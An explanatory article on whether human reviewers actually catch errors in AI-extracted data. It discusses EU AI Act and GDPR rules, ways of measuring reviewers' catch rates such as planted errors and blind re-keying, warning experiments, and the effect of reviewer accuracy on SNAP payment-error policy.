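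*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A supplier does not control, for example, how many documents an employer expects a clerk to clear in an hour.

Article 14 is not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites late technical standards as one reason for the change. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the resulting delay covers the sections on high-risk systems, including Article 14. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

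Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) argue that the reviewer has to assess the machine's output actively, not just approve it.

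The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view in guidelines they revised in 2018. An organization can't avoid Article 22 by having a person routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a decision that a clerk rubber-stamps can still count as fully automated.

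### Why most invoices fall outside both rules

Paying a plumber's invoice is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including employment, credit and public benefits, and several of its entries apply only to systems that evaluate people. In its examples, the Commission places software that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement outside the rules on public benefits.

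Article 22 also protects people, not companies. A plumber who works as a sole trader is a person in law, but an ordinary payment for finished work is unlikely to count as a significant decision about them. Companies that use AI for invoices have a lighter duty under the AI Act to support their staff's understanding of AI.

The position may change if the same software reads payslips for a benefits office. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas when they perform only a narrow procedural task, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is a fair description of document extraction. But under the draft guidelines, a preparatory function linked to a high-risk system loses the exemption if its outputs "materially influence the examination of an individual case". If the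 software reads a monthly income of €1,400 as €1,900 and another program uses that number to calculate the benefit, the extraction seems to have this kind of influence.

In some of the Commission's examples, the exemption depends on what the case handler does. A tool that summarizes medical reports is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that supplies facts such as an applicant's age is exempt for a similar reason. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement counts as evidence that the machine's task is narrow or preparatory, but a supplier can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human review.

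The exemption depends on case handlers reviewing the extracted data, but in practice they may approve whatever the software extracts. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system, but neither step measures how well case handlers check the data. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, so the Commission may interpret the exemption differently in the final version.

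In the Commission's examples, software that a health insurer uses to decide whether a claim is valid or how much to pay falls outside Annex III. Article 22 could still apply if the software refuses a patient's claim and nobody really checks the refusal.

### What sign-offs, edits and timings leave open

An organization that wants to show its review is real will probably start with its records. A sign-off proves only that someone clicked a button. Lonkar recommends also recording the time taken, the reason for each change and any later correction. Later corrections are useful, but they show only the errors that somebody noticed.

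The edit rate, or the share of fields that reviewers change, looks more informative. In the earlier notation it is

edit rate = ec + (1 − e)f

where e is the machine's error rate, c the catch rate and f the rate of wrong changes. One known number can't determine three unknown ones, which is why a good machine with a careful reviewer and a poor machine with a careless one could both produce about 170 changes in the earlier example. A drop in the edit rate over several months is just as ambiguous, since the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

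The edit rate becomes useful once someone has measured the machine's error rate separately. If the machine gets 2% of fields wrong and reviewers change only 0.5%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

Review times can expose only the worst rubber-stamping, since participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment spent as long on wrong answers as on right ones. A log of which source passages a reviewer opened might be better evidence, because people in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment who checked a dashboard's information more thoroughly also chose more suitable job applicants. But reviewers who know that a supervisor is counting their clicks can open passages without reading them.

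### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors give a direct estimate of the catch rate. A test with 100 of them could work as follows:

1. Find 100 documents whose true values are certain, for example because two people keyed them separately and agreed.
2. Replace one correct value in each with a wrong one. Copy mistakes that the machine has really made, such as a misread digit or an order date in the due-date field, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.
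3. Apply the usual automatic checks and warning colors, so that a planted error looks like a real one.
4. Mix the documents into the ordinary queue over several weeks, spreading them across reviewers and times of day.
5. Hold the altered documents back after review, so that nobody pays a wrong account.
6. Count how many wrong values the reviewers changed, and check whether the replacements are right.

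Adding some unaltered documents with known values would also measure wrong changes, which the edit rate hides as well.

Suppose the reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors. The result could be partly luck, so the company needs a range. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, the catch rate is between about 71% and 87%. For a machine that makes 200 errors in 10,000 fields, this means that reviewers confirm somewhere between 27 and 58 of them.

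A hundred errors are enough to judge a team but too few to judge individual clerks. If five clerks see 20 errors each and one catches 16, the interval for that clerk's catch rate runs from 58% to 92%. The team's interval is somewhat too narrow when clerks differ a lot, because the formula treats the 100 results as independent.

The test also changes the conditions it measures. If the machine is 98% accurate, adding 100 errors to 10,000 fields raises the share of wrong fields from 2% to 3%. If it is 99.9% accurate, the share rises elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. Reviewers who meet more errors may become more alert, as people did when Becker and colleagues mixed known targets into a visual search. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate in an ordinary week.

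Planting errors less often reduces this problem but makes the test take longer. A company with the more accurate machine would have to plant one error in every 5,000 fields to add only one for every five real ones, and would need 500,000 fields to collect 100 results. It could instead keep planting errors permanently. Any extra alertness would then be part of the normal job, so the higher catch rate would be real.

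To find out how many of the misses pre-filling caused, the company can also give the same 100 fields, left empty, to comparable clerks.

### Typing a sample of confirmed fields again

Blind re-keying finds real errors without disturbing the queue. The company draws a random sample of fields that reviewers confirmed without changes. A second person sees the scan and an empty field and types in the value. Software compares this entry with the confirmed one, and a third person settles each mismatch from the scan without knowing which value came from the review.

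Errors among confirmed fields are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 0.5% of confirmed fields are wrong, the company must re-key 2,000 of them to find about ten errors. At ten seconds a field, the typing takes about five and a half hours. The typist would also make about six mistakes at the pooled error rate for single entry, so the third person would have about 16 mismatches to settle.

Ten errors in 2,000 fields suggest a true error rate between about 0.3% and 0.9%. Lonkar stresses that finding no errors would not mean the rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n items gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.15% for 2,000 fields.

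These figures assume that the fields are independent, so sampling one field from each of 2,000 invoices is much better than sampling 20 fields from each of 100. A bad scan tends to cause errors in several fields of the same invoice, and Lonkar notes that even different invoices from one supplier may not be independent.

Re-keying measures the share of confirmed values that are wrong. Together with the record of edits, it also gives the catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers corrected. Suppose reviewers changed 170 of 10,000 fields, and a check shows that 160 of those changes corrected a real error. If 0.5% of the other 9,830 fields are wrong, reviewers missed about 49 errors, and the catch rate is 160/(160 + 49), or 77%. Allowing for sampling error in the 2,000 re-keyed fields, the catch rate could be anywhere from 64% to 86%.

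The estimate is somewhat too favorable because re-keying can't reveal an error that the typist repeats. This hardly matters for clearly printed totals, but for expense categories and other fields that need judgment, the typist might repeat up to a third of the errors, as independent coders at the National Center for Health Statistics seem to have done.

Both tests are worth running. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot, or the reviewers suspected they were being tested.

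### Warnings and source links

If the tests find a low catch rate, the easiest remedy is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. This is also close to what Article 14 requires for automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue samples had more dark cells or more light cells. A suggested answer, which they believed came from an AI, appeared above each picture. The suggestion was wrong for 10 of the 60 pictures, all with the same mix of colors.

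The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer for those ten pictures.

| Experiment | Suggestions, no warning | Suggestions and a warning | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | – |
| 2 (198 people online) | 30% | 17% | – |
| 3 (243 people online) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warned group read that 20% of the suggestions were wrong. A third group read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and got 20% of the pictures wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors is better than emphasizing accuracy, although the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant.

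The second and third experiments used the same general warning and almost the same procedure, but the warning had a clear effect only in the second. Chance probably explains part of the difference, and the real benefit may lie between the two results. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people who worked alone. Yet those who noticed errors had a good idea of how unreliable the system was, estimating that about 20% of its suggestions were wrong when the true figure was 17%.

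A warning takes almost no effort to add, and it didn't noticeably increase how often people rejected correct suggestions. But the online tasks took less than 15 minutes on average, and a clerk who sees the same message every morning may soon stop reading it.

Reminding reviewers of their responsibility may do less than warning them about possible system errors. Kupfer and colleagues found that participants checked more thoroughly after reading about such errors, but not after reading that the decision was their responsibility. The evidence is mixed, since earlier flight simulation studies found that responsibility for accuracy could reduce automation bias. Still, a company should be wary of assuming that clerks will check more carefully just because they must sign a statement that they are accountable.

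Links to the source text make checking quicker because the reviewer doesn't have to search the page. None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of links on the catch rate. The software in the Shanghai trial had them, and its reviewers still confirmed many of the machine's errors. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations of an AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Links are simpler than explanations, but this result is a reason not to expect too much from them.

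A link can also lead a reviewer to the wrong date. Lonkar proposes showing more context, including the exact text on the page, the software's interpretation of it and the column it came from. On a bank statement, for example, the reviewer would see both the printed "(480,000.00)" and the negative number the software derived from it. This should help reviewers catch values that the software reads correctly but misinterprets, though Lonkar has no data on whether it does.

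Links mainly add technical work, because the software has to store the position of every value, but many products already do this. Links may also lead reviewers to look only at the highlighted spot and stop noticing what the software left out.

### Blank fields and a second extraction

The 4% error rate in Vicente and Matute's third experiment is good evidence for leaving some fields blank. People easily classified most of the pictures that the AI got wrong, as long as they didn't see its answer. Showing that reviewers rubber-stamp requires comparing their work with what people do when they can't see the AI's answer, although classifying colored cells is very different from checking invoices.

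Suggestions also helped on the mirror-image pictures, for which the AI was right. People without suggestions got 13% of these wrong, and people with them got 3% to 5% wrong. Across all 60 pictures, though, the groups with suggestions made about twice as many errors, roughly 6% compared with 3%. Suggestions from a more accurate machine might have reduced errors overall, as the pre-filled forms did in Shanghai. It therefore makes sense to leave a field blank only if people can fill it in reliably and an error would be expensive. A supplier's bank account number usually meets both conditions.

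Suppose a clerk types the account number and total from 1,000 invoices instead of confirming pre-filled values, and this takes 15 seconds longer per invoice. The extra work takes just over four hours and costs about $125 at $30 an hour. The software can keep its own values hidden and compare them with the clerk's afterward, which also catches typing slips. In the earlier examples, ordinary review left about 50 wrong fields in 10,000, and retyping with a comparison left 21. For these 2,000 fields, the change would prevent about six errors, worth about $600 at $100 an error.

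Clerks who have used the software for a long time may still be influenced by it when they work without it. After Vicente and Matute switched the suggestions off, people who had seen them without a warning still got 24% of the relevant pictures wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never seen them. People who had seen them with a warning got 15% wrong, which was not significantly different from the 24%. A clerk who has spent months approving a misclassified expense might enter the same wrong category in a blank field. For the re-keying test, it would be safer to use people who don't normally review the machine's output.

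A second model is much cheaper than having a person retype everything, and people then need to look only at the fields where the two models differ. How well this works depends on how often both models make the same mistake.

Suppose two models each get 200 of 10,000 fields wrong, software flags the fields where they disagree, and people settle 5% of those wrongly. If the models make the same mistake in 20 fields, people check about 360 fields and about 38 errors remain. If the models make the same mistake in 60 fields, people check about 280 and about 74 errors remain. A person who reviews all 10,000 fields and catches 80% of errors leaves about 50.

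Two models from different companies might share few mistakes, or they might misread the same smudged digits. Even two runs of the same model shared only one error in Gartlehner's small test, but a company should measure the overlap on its own documents before it relies on a match between models. Otherwise, the shared errors will enter the accounts unnoticed.

### Food benefits and an assumed correction rate

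A policy can depend heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch, even when nobody has measured it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a state whose SNAP payment errors reach 6% of the benefits it issues will have to pay at least 5% of benefit costs, which can mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

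States can reduce SNAP payment errors by having experienced staff check cases before the first payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates several ways to choose what they check. In one, a language model reads the case file and flags possible errors, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In another, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers look for errors without flags to guide them. In a combined method, reviewers check the flagged cases in order of risk, then search the unflagged ones.

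The main simulation assumes the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. The table shows how many of 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) would get below the 6% threshold at different correction rates.

| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags alone | AI flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
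| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Better AI can't fully make up for careless reviewers. With AI flags alone, the share of errors corrected is the share the AI flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct, so an AI that flags 60% of errors has the same effect as reviewers who correct 60% of those flagged. In the combined method, poor correction does more damage than poor flagging. A reviewer may still search a case later if the AI flagged nothing in it, but nobody searches a flagged case again, so an error that the reviewer dismisses stays in the payment. The combined method brings 25 jurisdictions below the threshold if the AI flags 60% of errors, and 24 if reviewers correct 60%.

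The main cost estimate also depends on how often reviewers succeed. At the median, review based only on risk scores costs about seven times as much as the combined method, assuming that reviewers succeed 80% of the time when they search a part of a case that has a flag and 50% of the time when it has none. If they succeed 80% of the time without flags too, the ratio falls to 2.8, and either method gets all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold.

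A simple calculation shows how a single state could end up on either side of the line. Let d be the share of error dollars that the AI could detect, a the share of those that it flags, and h the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers check every flag, the payment error rate falls to roughly

new rate = old rate × (1 − d × a × h)

In a state with an error rate of 9%, d = 0.6 and a = 0.8, the rate falls to 5.5% if reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors, and the state avoids the charge. If they correct 60%, the rate falls only to 6.4% and the state has to pay. The break-even correction rate is about 69%.

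Reviewers of pre-filled forms in Shanghai caught between 54% and 71% of errors, so 80% is not a safe assumption. Flags might produce better results than pre-filled values, because the reviewer knows where to look for a mistake, but they might also lead to wrong changes. In the simulation, a false flag takes a reviewer five minutes but never leads them to change a correct payment.

Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve flags. Planting errors in the queue would be one way to do this. If reviewers in the example state corrected 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their correction rate would start at 71%, just above the 69% that the state needs.
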